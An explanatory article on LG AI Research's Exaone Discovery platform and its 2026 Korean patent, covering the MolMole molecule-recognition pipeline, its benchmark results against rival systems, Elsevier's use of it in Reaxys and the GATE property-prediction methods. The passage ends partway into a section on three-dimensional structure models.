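# Exaone Discovery: LG AI Research's platform and patent for finding new materials and drugs

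## What did LG announce, and what is Exaone Discovery?

On 3 February 2026, LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of South Korea's LG Group, announced a Korean patent on Exaone Discovery, its platform for finding new materials and drugs. The platform extracts chemical structures from research papers and patents, predicts how molecules will behave and proposes new ones. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, gave the patent's number as 2869378. LG claimed that day that the patent covers the whole workflow of research on a new substance, whereas AI patents usually cover a formula or an algorithm. It also claimed that the platform had completed a review of cosmetics materials in one day, a task that used to take 22 months.

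The patent was registered before the announcement, but it is unclear how long before. LG said only that it had "recently completed" the registration, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reviewing 40 Million Substances in a Single Day* (2026), the fullest English report of the news. LG AI Research's own July summary, *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026), says the registration happened "earlier this year". Taken literally, that means January or the first days of February, but the writer may have been thinking of the announcement.

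The filing date, rather than either of those dates, determines whether the invention was new. Examiners compare the invention with the prior art, meaning everything that anyone had made public before that date. This includes papers, earlier patents, products on sale and the applicant's own publications, except those covered by a one-year grace period under Korean law.

A patent's reach depends on its claims, the numbered sentences that define what it protects. A rival generally infringes a claim only by using all of its parts, known as elements. According to Asia Business Daily, LG's claims set out a sequence of steps: extract the molecular structures from an unstructured document (one that mixes text and drawings in no fixed format), number them, predict the label that a researcher's question calls for, design experiments and predict new substances. LG calls this a "blocking patent" and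 says that anyone who wants a system of this kind will need a licence. LG made that statement in a press announcement about its own patent, and the wording of the claims may or may not support it.

The platform is designed to spare researchers from drawing molecules or entering their formulas by hand. It gives each molecule it finds in a document a short label, such as "m3". The researcher can then select a structure on the page, or ask about m3 in ordinary language, and get predicted experimental results. LG bases its argument against competitors largely on this convenience. It concedes that others may build AI models that perform as well, but says their users would still have to enter or link the structures themselves.

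English reports differ on what LG did in a day. Asia Business Daily refers to "more than 40 million synthesized substances", which suggests that chemists had made them all. Financial News' *LG AI Research Registers AI Patent to Accelerate New Materials* (2026) more clearly states that LG evaluated whether each of more than 40 million substances, if synthesised, would have the properties that cosmetics need, be easy to make and generate nothing harmful. A computer made these predictions in a day. Both newspapers report LG's own figures.

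### LG AI Research and the Exaone models

LG founded the institute in December 2020 as a think tank for AI research across the group. By November 2026 it had filed 1,131 patent applications, 537 of them Korean, according to 황 (2026) in *LG AI연구원, AI 학습 데이터 저작권 분석 기술로 국가지식재산위원장상*. These can be listed under another name. IPQwery's patent listing *LG Management Development Institute Co., Ltd* shows that company as the owner of inventions by the institute's two co-heads.

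Exaone, short for "Expert AI for everyone", is the institute's family of large AI models. LG (2021) introduced the first of them in December 2021. It had 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), worked in Korean and English, and could handle images as well as text. LG planned from the beginning to use Exaone in the search for materials, and wanted the model to learn from some 20 million chemistry documents covering a century. New versions have followed about once a year. In August 2024 the institute opened a lightweight version of Exaone 3.0 to anyone for research (LG, *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개*, 2024). The current flagship, K-Exaone, came out in January 2026 and ranked seventh in the world, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. In August it advanced to the third phase of South Korea's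 project to develop independent AI models (Money Today, *LG 'K-EXAONE' Advances to Third Phase of Independent AI Model Development*, 2026).

LG usually calls Exaone Discovery a platform, while Nam (2026), in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*, calls it a model specialising in science. "Platform" fits better, since LG has described separate technologies inside it for reading documents, designing molecules and predicting how a synthesis will turn out. Although it shares the Exaone family name, it differs in kind from a general language model. LG also markets a research assistant as its AI Co-Scientist, and in February it described Exaone Discovery as the core technology behind that assistant. Google's similarly named system is unrelated.

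### Designing, making and testing a material

LG companies sell cosmetics, batteries, display panels and chemicals, and many of these products depend on finding the right molecule. LG (2022) gave two examples of how large the search can be. Lithium-sulphur batteries, a candidate for the next generation of batteries, cannot reach the market without a suitable electrolyte, the medium that carries charge inside the cell, and the number of possible compounds is practically infinite. For the light-emitting materials in OLED screens, there are trillions of molecules to choose from, and by LG's account more than a decade of research had struggled to produce results. According to LG's Korean release of the same day, *초거대 AI ‘엑사원’, 산업 현장 난제 해결사로 나섰다* (2022), people had been searching by experiment or simulation, which took a great deal of time and money and seldom succeeded.

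Chemists usually work in a cycle. A chemist starts with a list of requirements (a cosmetic ingredient might have to dissolve in water, not irritate the skin and keep for two years in a bottle) and draws a molecule that could plausibly meet them. Someone then has to synthesise it from available chemicals, which may take several reactions in a row, any of which can fail. If the synthesis works, the laboratory measures the product's properties. Usually something falls short, so the chemist alters the structure and repeats the process. Even a material that meets the requirements is still far from commercial use. *Accelerated chemical science with AI* identifies the time between initial discovery and commercial use as the problem chemistry most needs to address.

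Virtual screening comes between drawing a molecule and making it. Researchers start with a long list of candidates, from a database or a program that generates structures, and have a computer predict the relevant properties of each one. They discard the candidates that miss a requirement, rank the rest and send a handful to the laboratory, which then has fewer molecules to synthesize. Those few still have to be made and tested, and the usefulness of the screening depends on how accurate the predictions were. If the computer scores a poor molecule too highly, the laboratory wastes some effort but discovers the mistake, whereas a good molecule that scores too low is dropped, and probably nobody ever learns that it was good.

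All this depends on property prediction, which means estimating a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity or boiling point, from its structure, without making it. A model learns patterns from molecules whose properties have been measured or calculated and applies them to new molecules. *Study on Denoising Distillation Model Using 3D Coordinates* (Ko, 2025), a post by a researcher at LG AI Research, describes such predictions as fast and "relatively accurate" in cases that are hard to simulate by traditional methods. The predictions tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike any in the training data, which is a problem for a tool meant to find something new.

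A computer also needs molecules in a form it can compare, but papers and patents often show a molecule only as a drawing, which a computer treats as just an image. 박 (2026), in *LG AI, 논문 그림 속 분자까지 읽는다…엘스비어 연구 플랫폼에 적용*, describes a drug researcher who overlooks a similar substance in a ten-year-old paper because its structure appears only as a picture. A common remedy is SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a chain. The hydrogen atoms are left out because the rules of bonding determine where they go. The same letters in the order COC stand for dimethyl ether, which is a gas at room temperature.

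### From reading papers to a patented workflow

LG first showed the part of Exaone Discovery that reads papers and patents. At an online event on 8 December 2022, LG AI Research presented a technology that let Exaone learn from the text, formulas, tables and images in these documents and turn them into a database. Until then, LG said, human experts had to collect and prepare such material before an AI could learn from it. LG's English account of the event already calls the platform Exaone Discovery, although the Korean release describes the same technology without that name.

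The two versions also differ on how well the system read drawings of molecules. A core component was optical chemical structure recognition, which converts a drawing into machine-readable form by identifying each atom and bond. The institute had a paper on it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In the English version, it outperforms existing models by a factor of more than one hundred in "recognition rate and efficiency". In the Korean release, the gain applies only to efficiency, which is more plausible because the recognition rate could rise that much only if older models got fewer than one drawing in a hundred right.

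Seven months later, the platform also had a Korean name and a larger role. LG's *초거대 멀티모달 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 2.0’ 공개* (2023) presented it on 19 July 2023 as one of three platforms built around the new Exaone 2.0, alongside Universe, for expert question answering, and Atelier, for images. By then the model had trained on about 45 million specialist documents and 350 million images. In the demonstration, the institute questioned the AI step by step about an additive for an environmentally friendly battery, using Universe and Discovery together. They reviewed the literature, extracted information about molecules from it, designed candidate structures and predicted the outcome of synthesising them. LG had therefore publicly shown most of this sequence two and a half years before it described the full sequence in February 2026.

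LG also forecast at that event that Exaone Discovery would cut trial-and-error syntheses from more than 10,000 to a few dozen, and research and development time from 40 months to five. The forecast covered a whole development project, including laboratory work, so it isn't comparable to the later one-day figure, which is for reviewing a list of candidates. LG planned to open the platform to the group's own chemistry and biology researchers in the last quarter of 2023.

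*Release of MolMole, an AI That Understands Chemical Molecular Structural Formula Information* (Jo, Chun and Kim, 2025) introduced MolMole, the institute's system for extracting molecules and reactions from whole document pages. According to the 2026 description of the platform, the software labels molecules it finds on a page so that researchers can ask about them by name, which connects the reading of documents to the prediction. In July 2026 the institute demonstrated the platform live at ICML, a machine-learning conference that Korea was hosting for the first time. LG AI Research said it was already applying the technology in hair care, cooling fluids, cosmetics, batteries, semiconductors and pharmaceutical research, but its list does not distinguish finished materials from projects that have barely begun.

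So far the platform has done the computational part of the cycle, and people have done the making and testing. To change that, LG announced an autonomous laboratory in September 2026. As Nam describes the plan, an AI model will predict the outcome of a synthesis, robots will carry out the experiment, and the AI will learn from the result and design the next one. 김 (2026), in *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도*, reported that the laboratory would start running by the end of the year. In November LG also signed an agreement with the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology, a national laboratory, to do joint research on AI in chemistry and to standardise chemical research data. The headline of the report by 구 (2026), *AI가 신물질 찾고 과학자가 검증”…화학硏·LG, 연구개발 혁신 맞손*, describes the existing division of labour, in which AI finds new substances and scientists verify them.

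## How does the platform read molecules in papers and patents?

A text search indexes only words, so it misses molecules that appear only as drawings. Authors often show a new compound's structure only in a figure and refer to it in the text by a number, such as "compound 12", that means nothing outside that paper. In a joint press release, *Elsevier and LG AI Research unlock more chemistry hidden in scientific images* (2026), LG and the scientific publisher Elsevier point out that researchers may then have to check documents by hand to find out whether anyone has already described a compound.

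A useful search has to compare the atoms in each molecule and the bonds between them, rather than the drawings as pictures. Chemists can draw the same molecule at different angles and with different abbreviations, so the pictures can have little in common. Changing a single letter from N to O, meanwhile, gives a nearly identical drawing of a different substance. Drawings also leave the reader to fill in many of the atoms and bonds. In the usual shorthand, each corner and each free end of a line stands for a carbon atom, the hydrogen atoms on carbon are not drawn, and a solid wedge means that the bond points towards the viewer.

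Structure recognition may output a SMILES string. A molecule can have more than one SMILES string (ethanol can be CCO or OCC), so programs rewrite the string in a fixed order before comparing it with others. InChI is another text format, with rules meant to always give a molecule the same string. A MOL file lists a molecule's atoms, their coordinates, and the bonds between them.

### From a page to a list of molecules

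*MolMole* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is LG's fullest public account of this step and presents a single pipeline of the same name. Exaone Discovery probably uses MolMole or a later version, but this is an inference. When LG AI Research described the platform in July 2026, it mentioned the automatic interpretation of molecular structures in the literature but did not name MolMole.

The user supplies a PDF, and the software turns each page into an image. It then works only from these images, so a scanned patent and a new journal article go through the same steps.

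A module named ViDetect looks for molecules and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. The box has to be accurate because if it cuts off an atom at the edge of the drawing, the remaining picture shows a different molecule, and no later step can restore the missing part.

ViReact reads reaction diagrams. A simple diagram has the starting materials on the left, an arrow with the solvent and temperature written above it, and the product on the right. The module finds each of these parts and classifies it as a reactant, a condition or a product. According to Jo and colleagues, this is difficult because reaction diagrams range from a single line to branching trees and networks, where the product of one step may be the starting material for several others.

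ViMore, the third module, reads the molecule inside each box. It detects the atoms and bonds, works out which atoms each bond connects and assembles them into a complete structure. If a drawing shows ethanol as a bent line with "OH" at one end, ViMore has to find the free end of the line, the corner, the letters and the two bonds. The free end and the corner are carbons and the letters mark an oxygen, so it can write the molecule as CCO. It can also produce InChI and MOL files. Many patents are available only as noisy scans, so its developers added techniques for handling them.

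Once a structure is in machine-readable form, other software can search for it or predict its properties, and a researcher can refer to it by its label. LG presented MolMole's ability to start from a whole PDF as its main practical advantage, because many recognition programs require someone to crop each molecule out of the page first. OpenChemIE, from 2024, was an earlier system with a complete workflow.

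### Detecting atoms or generating a string

Many other recognition programs treat the task as image captioning. A neural network takes the drawing and generates a SMILES string one piece at a time, after training on many drawings paired with their strings. DECIMER, one of the systems LG used for comparison, works this way. Each piece depends on both the drawing and the pieces before it. If part of the drawing is unclear, the network may continue with whatever usually comes next in its training data, and the finished string can describe a plausible molecule that is not the one on the page.

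ViMore avoids this problem because it builds the structure from parts it has located in the image. LG has preferred this approach since at least 2022, when it contrasted its earlier recognition model, which identified each atom and type of bond, with captioning systems that treat the whole molecule as a single string. A structure assembled from detected parts is also easier to check, since a person can trace an atom back to its place on the page. The structure can still be wrong if the detector overlooks a faint bond or mistakes one letter for another.

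*MolRecBench-Wild* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests recognition systems on drawings from recent journals, shows how bad the errors can be. One drawing showed a carbon atom attached to two chlorine atoms and two phenyl groups, which are rings of six carbon atoms that chemists abbreviate as "Ph". DECIMER turned both phenyl groups into "Pb", the symbol for lead. Mathpix, a commercial tool for converting documents, produced a molecule with four chlorine atoms and a phosphorus atom, although the drawing contained no phosphorus. A chemist who compared either result with the drawing would notice the error immediately, but a program that received only the SMILES string might miss it.

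The two approaches overlap more than LG's contrast suggests. MolScribe, another of LG's comparison systems, uses a generative model, but it predicts the full graph of atoms and bonds before converting it to SMILES, so Yang and colleagues class it as graph-based. MolMole's advantage over MolScribe therefore cannot come only from predicting atoms and bonds as an intermediate step.

### LG's own test in 2025

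LG wanted to measure performance on whole pages, because existing tests used already cropped images of molecules. It assembled 550 pages, 300 from patents and 250 from articles, on which annotators had marked 3,897 molecules and 1,022 reactions. For molecules, it compared MolMole with two pairs of existing programs, in which one program finds the drawings and the other converts them: DECIMER Segmentation with DECIMER Image Transformer, and MolDetect with MolScribe. For reactions, it compared MolMole with ReactionDataExtractor 2.0 and RxnScribe.

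The results use three measures. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the molecules on the page that the system gets right. A cautious system that reports only the clearest drawings can have high precision and poor recall, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a document contains 20 molecules and a program returns 18 structures, of which 16 are correct, its precision is 16/18, or 0.89, and its recall is 16/20, or 0.80. The F1 score is 0.84.

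In the combined test, MolMole got credit for a molecule only if it both found the drawing and converted it correctly. This strict rule makes sense for chemistry, because a structure with one wrong atom is a different substance. But it also means that a nearly correct structure scores no better than a completely wrong one.

MolMole's combined F1 was 0.891 on patents and 0.868 on articles, so very roughly, it missed or misread one molecule in nine in the patents and one in eight in the articles. Jo and colleagues reported that MolMole had higher precision and recall than both combinations of programs, and that ViReact outperformed its two competitors on reactions.

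LG also tested ViMore alone on four public collections of cropped drawings, CLEF, JPO, UOB and USPTO, where an answer had to match the correct SMILES string or InChI key (a short code computed from the InChI) exactly. ViMore came first on three of them, including JPO, a set of Japanese patent drawings with low resolution and irregular structures. On the fourth, LG claimed only that it performed at a similar level to the best existing models.

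LG built the page-level test set itself and trained MolMole on private data. Neither is unusual, but together they make the comparison hard to interpret. LG may have unintentionally chosen similar documents for training and testing. The competing programs also had no access to LG's training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of MolMole's lead comes from its design and how much from better training examples.

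LG AI Research had promised on the project page to release the test set and the software around June 2025, and part of the test set is now public. The released dataset, *MolMole_Patent300*, contains the 300 patent pages, with the location of each molecule and a MOL file giving its correct structure. LG withheld the 250 article pages because of copyright. Other researchers can run their own programs on the patent pages and compare their scores with LG's, but they cannot repeat the test on articles, where MolMole did worse.

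### What the scores mean for a whole document

Researchers work with whole documents rather than isolated molecules, so small error rates add up. At a recall of 0.887, about the level of MolMole's combined scores, the system would on average miss or misread slightly more than two molecules in a patent with 20. If errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 20 correctly is about 9% (0.887^20).

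Errors are unlikely to be independent. A poor scan affects every drawing on the page, and an author who uses an unusual style will use it throughout. Errors therefore cluster, so more than 9% of such documents would probably have none, while others would have many. The average stays the same, and a chemist would still have reason to check any structure that matters.

Which errors matter most depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a molecule is new worries mainly about drawings the software misses, because one of them could show the earlier discovery. For property prediction, a misread structure is worse than a missing one, because the platform would calculate a toxicity or boiling point for the wrong molecule, and the number might look plausible. A researcher who selects a structure on the page can compare the software's reading with the drawing, but doing that for every molecule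 in thousands of patents would be impractical.

### Is it 100 times better than other models?

In February 2026, Asia Business Outlook's *LG AI Research Patents EXAONE Discovery AI for Science* reported LG's claim that the platform reads chemical structures "over 100×" better than current models. The figure appears to come from LG's December 2022 announcement. The English version of that announcement, unlike the Korean one, applied the figure to accuracy as well as efficiency.

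Three other details in the 2026 Asia Business Outlook article also appear in LG's 2022 release: solvent candidates for lithium-sulphur batteries, the prediction of neoantigens for cancer vaccines, and a saving of more than 50% in the time LG Innotek needs to adjust camera lenses and sensors. The release presents the lens project as a separate example of AI in industry, while the article attributes it to Exaone Discovery. The "current models" in the claim were therefore those of 2022, and LG compared them with a system older than MolMole.

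MolMole's own results show far less than a hundredfold reduction in errors. On patents, its error rates were roughly 2.5 to 3 times lower than those of the competing programs, a large improvement for anyone who has to correct the output by hand. It still made about one error in every nine molecules, while a hundredfold reduction from the same starting point would have left about three in every thousand.

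A hundredfold gain is easier to believe for speed than for accuracy. *MolParser-Mobile* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recognition model that processes 1,520 molecules a second on one graphics card, 38 times as many as its predecessor from the same company, with better overall accuracy. LG's Korean wording may therefore have been accurate for its 2022 model. Even so, it is a claim about efficiency and does not support the idea that Exaone Discovery makes a hundred times fewer mistakes than its current competitors.

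### Harder tests and newer systems

Since LG's evaluation, several groups have published harder tests and better systems. None of the four 2026 papers discussed here tests MolMole, so LG's figures still lack an independent check. One reason may be that LG planned to offer the software through an interactive demonstration, which is less convenient than a downloadable program for testing thousands of images.

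LG and most of the later groups used MolScribe as a baseline, so its scores offer an indirect comparison of the tests. The table shows MolScribe's accuracy on different collections and the best result in the same paper.

| Collection | Source of the drawings | MolScribe | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO | US patents | 93.1% | 94.7% | Yuan and colleagues |
| CLEF | Patents | 88.9% | 93.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
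| UOB | Patents | 87.4% | 92.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| JPO | Japanese patents | 76.2% | 86.5% | Yuan and colleagues |
| OCIE | Journal figures | 73.5% | 88.3% | Yuan and colleagues |
| JIE | Recent journal figures | 61.8% | 84.3% | Yuan and colleagues |
| BioVista | 500 scientific papers | 45.5% | 80.1% | Fang and colleagues |
| MolRecBench-Wild | 820 chemistry papers | 41.1% | 41.1% | Yang and colleagues |

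The rows are only roughly comparable because the groups score abbreviations and incomplete structures differently. Even so, a program that does very well on US patents fails on more than half the drawings in the two collections at the bottom of the table.

Yang and colleagues built MolRecBench-Wild to expose this gap. They collected 5,029 drawings from recent papers. According to the paper's supplement, half came from two leading journals, *Angewandte Chemie* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Chemically trained annotators marked each drawing for 37 possible difficulties. Some are visual, such as coloured backgrounds, blurred lines and stray arrows. Others are chemical, such as bonds to metal atoms or a circle that stands for a whole group of atoms. Of the 18 systems tested, MolScribe had the highest score for SMILES, at 41.05%.

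The researchers selected images across the levels of difficulty, so hard drawings are more common in the collection than in an ordinary paper, and the 59% error rate does not apply to all molecules in journals. JIE, which contains 1,779 molecules from 243 recent journal figures, may be closer to everyday use. MolScribe scored 61.8% on it.

Yang and colleagues also count LG's released patent pages among the older, simpler benchmarks. By their count, the pages contain 2,469 molecules and cover fewer than ten of the 18 visual difficulties and fewer than three of the 19 chemical ones. LG had described patents as difficult because of their low-resolution scans and crowded pages. Both descriptions may be right, since a bad scan of an ordinary molecule and a sharp, colourful drawing of a metal complex are hard to read for different reasons. But MolMole's lower score on articles fits the view that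 journals are now the harder source. It could score well below 0.868 on a collection like JIE, though only a test would show that.

#### Repairing errors instead of discarding them

The large improvements on OCIE and JIE come from *ViCoR* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system that corrects the output of other programs. It starts with MolScribe's answer and redraws it with every atom where MolScribe found it. A model then compares the new drawing with the original. If they differ, it uses numbers printed on the atoms to make a specific change, such as replacing one atom or deleting a bond. It repeats the comparison after each correction, up to three times, and rejects the structure if the drawings still don't match.

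This raised accuracy from 73.5% to 88.3% on OCIE and from 61.8% to 84.3% on JIE. For a database, the rejection step may be even more useful. The system accepted 89.0% of its structures on OCIE, and 97.5% of those were correct. Discarding MolScribe's least confident answers until the rest reached the same accuracy left only 52.3% of them.

If the method performed as it did on OCIE, a person would need to examine about two drawings in a document with 20 molecules. The chance that all the accepted drawings were read correctly would be about 64%, again assuming independent errors. The method needs a recogniser that records where each atom is. ViMore detects atoms in the image, so something similar should be possible for MolMole.

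#### Is ViMore's approach the better one?

Newer results give only mixed support to LG's preference for detecting atoms over writing strings. On MolRecBench-Wild, MolScribe and two other graph-based systems scored just over 40%, against 22.8% for DECIMER, which writes strings. But MolGrapher, which is also graph-based, scored only 20.3%.

MolParser-Mobile's results suggest the opposite. It writes strings directly, in an extended version of SMILES, and scored 80.1% on BioVista, compared with 45.5% for MolScribe. Its advantage was greatest on Markush structures, which are drawings that use placeholders such as "R" to represent a family of molecules. Patents use them to claim many related compounds at once. MolParser-Mobile read 80.5% of these structures correctly, compared with 15.6% for MolScribe and none for DECIMER.

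Training data probably matters more than the choice between the two designs. Fang and colleagues trained their model on more than 18 million images, including about 10 million from real documents, and then on a smaller set that people had labelled. Like LG, they had an advantage in some of their testing, because one of their two recognition tests, on which the model scored 82.3%, comes from the same wider project as the model. Even so, their results make it more likely that LG's private data accounts for a good part of MolMole's lead over older programs.

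General-purpose AI models are also improving quickly at this task, although specialised systems remain ahead. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o read 13.9% of the OCIE drawings correctly and the much newer GPT-5.6 read 49.0%. When GPT-5.6 was given both the image and MolScribe's answer to revise, it read 78.9% correctly, better than MolScribe alone but about nine points below ViCoR.

### Elsevier's use of the technology

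The best outside evidence for LG's technology is its use by a customer, Elsevier. On 15 September 2026 the two companies announced that Elsevier was using LG's chemical vision technology to extract substances from images for Reaxys, its chemistry database. 박 explains that chemists consult Reaxys to find out whether anyone has studied a substance, how they made it and under what conditions. Chemists can now also find substances there that appear only in drawings.

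The technology is almost certainly MolMole or a successor. The companies say it combines molecule detection, reaction diagram parsing and structure recognition, which are MolMole's three functions, and they link to LG's 2025 post about MolMole for details of its performance.

Elsevier says that it tested the full system on its own data and tools, and that it checks each extraction process against existing Reaxys benchmarks before putting it into service. Elsevier sells Reaxys to people who depend on its accuracy and would complain if the new entries were full of errors, so its decision to use the system is better evidence of practical value than a score LG obtained on its own test set.

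But neither company published an error rate, the number of structures added or the results of Elsevier's checks. The announcement promises faster and more accurate extraction but gives no figure for either, and the only benchmark it cites is LG's. Hwayoung Edward Lee of LG AI Research said the institute had designed the model to work with "human-expert precision", but the announcement doesn't compare it with human experts.

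Elsevier also uses the technology within a larger process of extraction and curation. If its staff or other software correct doubtful structures, Reaxys could be reliable even if the technology misreads one molecule in nine. The use in Reaxys therefore shows that the technology is good enough to be useful in such a process, but its output may still need checking. Elsevier has adopted only the part of Exaone Discovery that reads drawings, so this use is not evidence about the parts that predict properties or design molecules.

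Inorganic and organometallic chemistry will be particularly challenging. Elsevier lists them among the fields where better extraction matters most, because their complex structures are harder to index. The standard formats, SMILES and MOL files, are also weakest in these fields. Yang and colleagues found that these formats cannot fully represent some of the bonds and symbols in recent papers, and had to devise a new notation to record the correct answers. A system that produces only the standard formats would lose some of this information even if it recognised every line in the drawing.

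### From molecules to whole reactions

So far Elsevier extracts individual substances, and the companies say reactions are the next stage. Reactions are considerably harder to extract because papers often show a general reaction once, with placeholders for the parts that vary, followed by a table of conditions or a grid of products. Recovering one complete reaction requires working out what each placeholder stands for and combining this with the table and perhaps a footnote. ViReact finds and classifies the parts of a reaction diagram, which is only the first step.

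In *RxnExBench*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on 266 such figures containing 3,565 reactions. A reaction counted as correct only if every required item matched. When the models had to give just the reactants, products and reagents, GPT-5.5 did best, with an F1 of 23.16%. When they also had to give the catalyst, solvent, temperature, time and other conditions, the best score was 8.86%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers did not test MolMole or any other specialised system, and GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-5.6 used in the ViCoR study, so current systems may score higher.

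Reading the molecules is only part of the problem. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the models the correct structures, and the models still had trouble connecting them with the rest of the figure. The work is slow for people too. They took nearly four hours on average to annotate one table of reaction conditions, and more than five and a half to annotate a grid of products. At that pace, even a system that is often wrong could save Elsevier's curators a good deal of time if it flagged the reactions they need to check.

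## How does it predict properties and propose new molecules?

Once a molecule is in machine-readable form, Exaone Discovery can estimate its properties and suggest alternatives. LG has disclosed less about these steps than about how the platform reads documents. Its announcements list what the platform can do, while the technical detail comes from the Materials Intelligence Lab, LG AI Research's chemistry group. The lab has published several methods, but LG has linked only one to the platform's work.

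Ko wrote in February 2025 that Exaone Discovery had "played a crucial role" in developing a cosmetic ingredient with better solubility and safety, and named a paper on "3D denoisers" as the foundation of the project. The platform therefore very likely used that method or one derived from it, though it may since have switched to another.

| Technology | Purpose | Link to Exaone Discovery |
|---|---|---|
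| 3D denoising distillation | Predicting properties from a flat structure | LG calls it the foundation of a project that used the platform |
| GATE | Predicting one property with help from others | Unconfirmed |
| Generative models and genetic algorithms | Proposing new molecules | LG says the lab uses them, without naming the platform |
| Molecular foundation model | Handling several chemical tasks in one model | Unconfirmed; LG has applied for a patent |
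| Crystal generator | Proposing inorganic crystals | Unconfirmed; LG announced its ranking alongside the platform |

### Learning from measured molecules

Property prediction usually starts by treating the molecule as a mathematical graph, in which the atoms are points and the bonds are lines joining them. Ethanol becomes a row of three points for carbon, carbon and oxygen. Dimethyl ether has a different graph because its oxygen is in the middle. The computer also attaches a few numbers to each atom and bond, such as the atomic number and the type of bond.

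A graph neural network updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours. After one round, the numbers for the carbon at the end of ethanol reflect the carbon next to it, and after two rounds they also reflect the oxygen. The network then combines all the atoms' numbers into a single list for the molecule, for example by averaging them. Its last part, the prediction head, turns that list into an estimate of one property, such as the boiling point.

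An untrained network gives meaningless estimates. During training it makes predictions for molecules with known values, and the training program adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. A common measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ(y − ŷ)²]

Here y is the measured value, ŷ is the prediction and N is the number of molecules. A lower score is better, and squaring the differences gives large errors extra weight.

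The main difficulty is a scarcity of measurements. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the cost of experiments, the complexity of the compounds and the secrecy of pharmaceutical data in *Scalable Multi-Task Transfer Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*. Each new boiling point requires someone to obtain a pure sample and measure it, whereas a language model can learn from vast amounts of existing text. The problem is worse in LG's projects for its sister companies. According to Ko, the structures and properties in these projects are rarely public, and sometimes no earlier project is similar enough for the lab to adapt its model.

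Test results also depend heavily on how researchers divide the data. If they assign molecules to training and testing at random, many test molecules will closely resemble ones in the training set. A scaffold split is a harder test, in which researchers group molecules by their core framework, mostly rings and the chains between them, and keep each group entirely in training or testing. The model then has to predict values for molecules with cores that were not in its training data, which is closer to what a search for new materials requires.

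### GATE: borrowing from related properties

One way around the shortage is transfer learning, in which a model uses plentiful data on one property (the source) to help predict another (the target). For example, boiling point and heat of vaporisation, the energy needed to turn a liquid into gas, both depend on how strongly molecules attract each other, so training a model on one can help it predict the other. But a poorly chosen source can make the predictions worse.

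*Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder for Inductive Transfer in Regression Tasks* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called GATE to make such transfers more reliable. A network trained on a property gives every molecule a position in an internal space. GATE treats the spaces for two properties like maps of the same territory in different projections. It uses molecules with known values for both properties, like towns marked on both maps, to learn how to convert positions in one space into positions in the other by way of a shared space.

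Training minimises a sum of five errors:

total = regression + α × autoencoder + β × consistency + γ × mapping + δ × distance

The regression term is the ordinary prediction error. The autoencoder term penalises the model if a position mapped into the shared space and back doesn't return to its starting point. The consistency term pulls a molecule's two positions together in the shared space. The mapping term checks that a position carried over from the source map still gives the correct value for the target property.

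The distance term helps align the parts of the maps that lie between known molecules. GATE makes slightly shifted copies of each molecule's position and requires the distance from the original to each copy to be the same on both maps. The maps may be curved, but a small enough patch of a smooth curved surface is almost flat, so straight-line distances are good enough. This term needs no measured values. When the researchers added the terms one by one, the distance term greatly reduced overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on others.

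The researchers tested GATE on 23 pairs of properties from 14 public datasets, against six alternatives, including training on the target property alone and training on both properties together. GATE had the lowest error on 12 pairs with a random split and on 13 with a scaffold split. No other method came first on more than five. GATE's average error was 9.8% lower than the next best method's on the random split and 14.3% lower on the scaffold split. The larger gain on the scaffold split, which tests molecules with unfamiliar cores, is encouraging for a tool meant to find new substances.

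In another test, the researchers replaced some extreme training values with badly wrong ones. GATE's predictions for those molecules stayed closer to the true values than those of a model trained on both properties in the usual way. This is useful because public chemical databases contain errors. Still, a 14% reduction in error doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough for a particular product.

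#### From pairs to 40 properties

*Multitask Extension of Geometrically Aligned Transfer Encoder* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several properties at once. This requires deciding how much each property should influence each of the others. With 40 properties there are 1,560 such influences (40 × 39), too many for a chemist to set by hand.

Lee and colleagues had the computer learn these settings, which they call transfer ratios. Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop adjusts the network on the training molecules while the ratios stay fixed. The outer loop then adjusts only the ratios, according to how well the network predicts the properties of separate validation molecules. The ratio for transfer from boiling point to density should rise if boiling-point data improve density predictions and fall if the data worsen them.

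On a scaffold split, learned ratios gave a lower error than fixed ratios for 31 of the 40 properties, and the average error fell by 4.4%. The effect varied widely between properties. The error nearly halved for one, from 0.252 to 0.133, but rose for another, from 0.650 to 0.739. A chemist interested in a single property would therefore need to check the result for that property.

It is unknown whether Exaone Discovery contains GATE. LabIndex, an undated third-party directory of AI laboratories, connects GATE with LG's screening for data-centre cooling fluids, but LG AI Research did not mention GATE in its July 2026 account of the fluid. The connection is plausible because the same small group develops both GATE and the method that LG does link to the platform. In 2025 Ko also wrote that the lab planned to combine the two by bringing differential geometry, the mathematics behind GATE, into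 distillation.

### Teaching a flat model about three dimensions

A graph records which atoms are connected but omits most of the molecule's shape, which affects, for example, how a drug fits into a protein. Models that use three-dimensional coordinates generally predict properties better. But finding accurate coordinates for a new molecule takes a quantum-mechanical calculation that needs too much computing time to be practical for a very long list of candidates.

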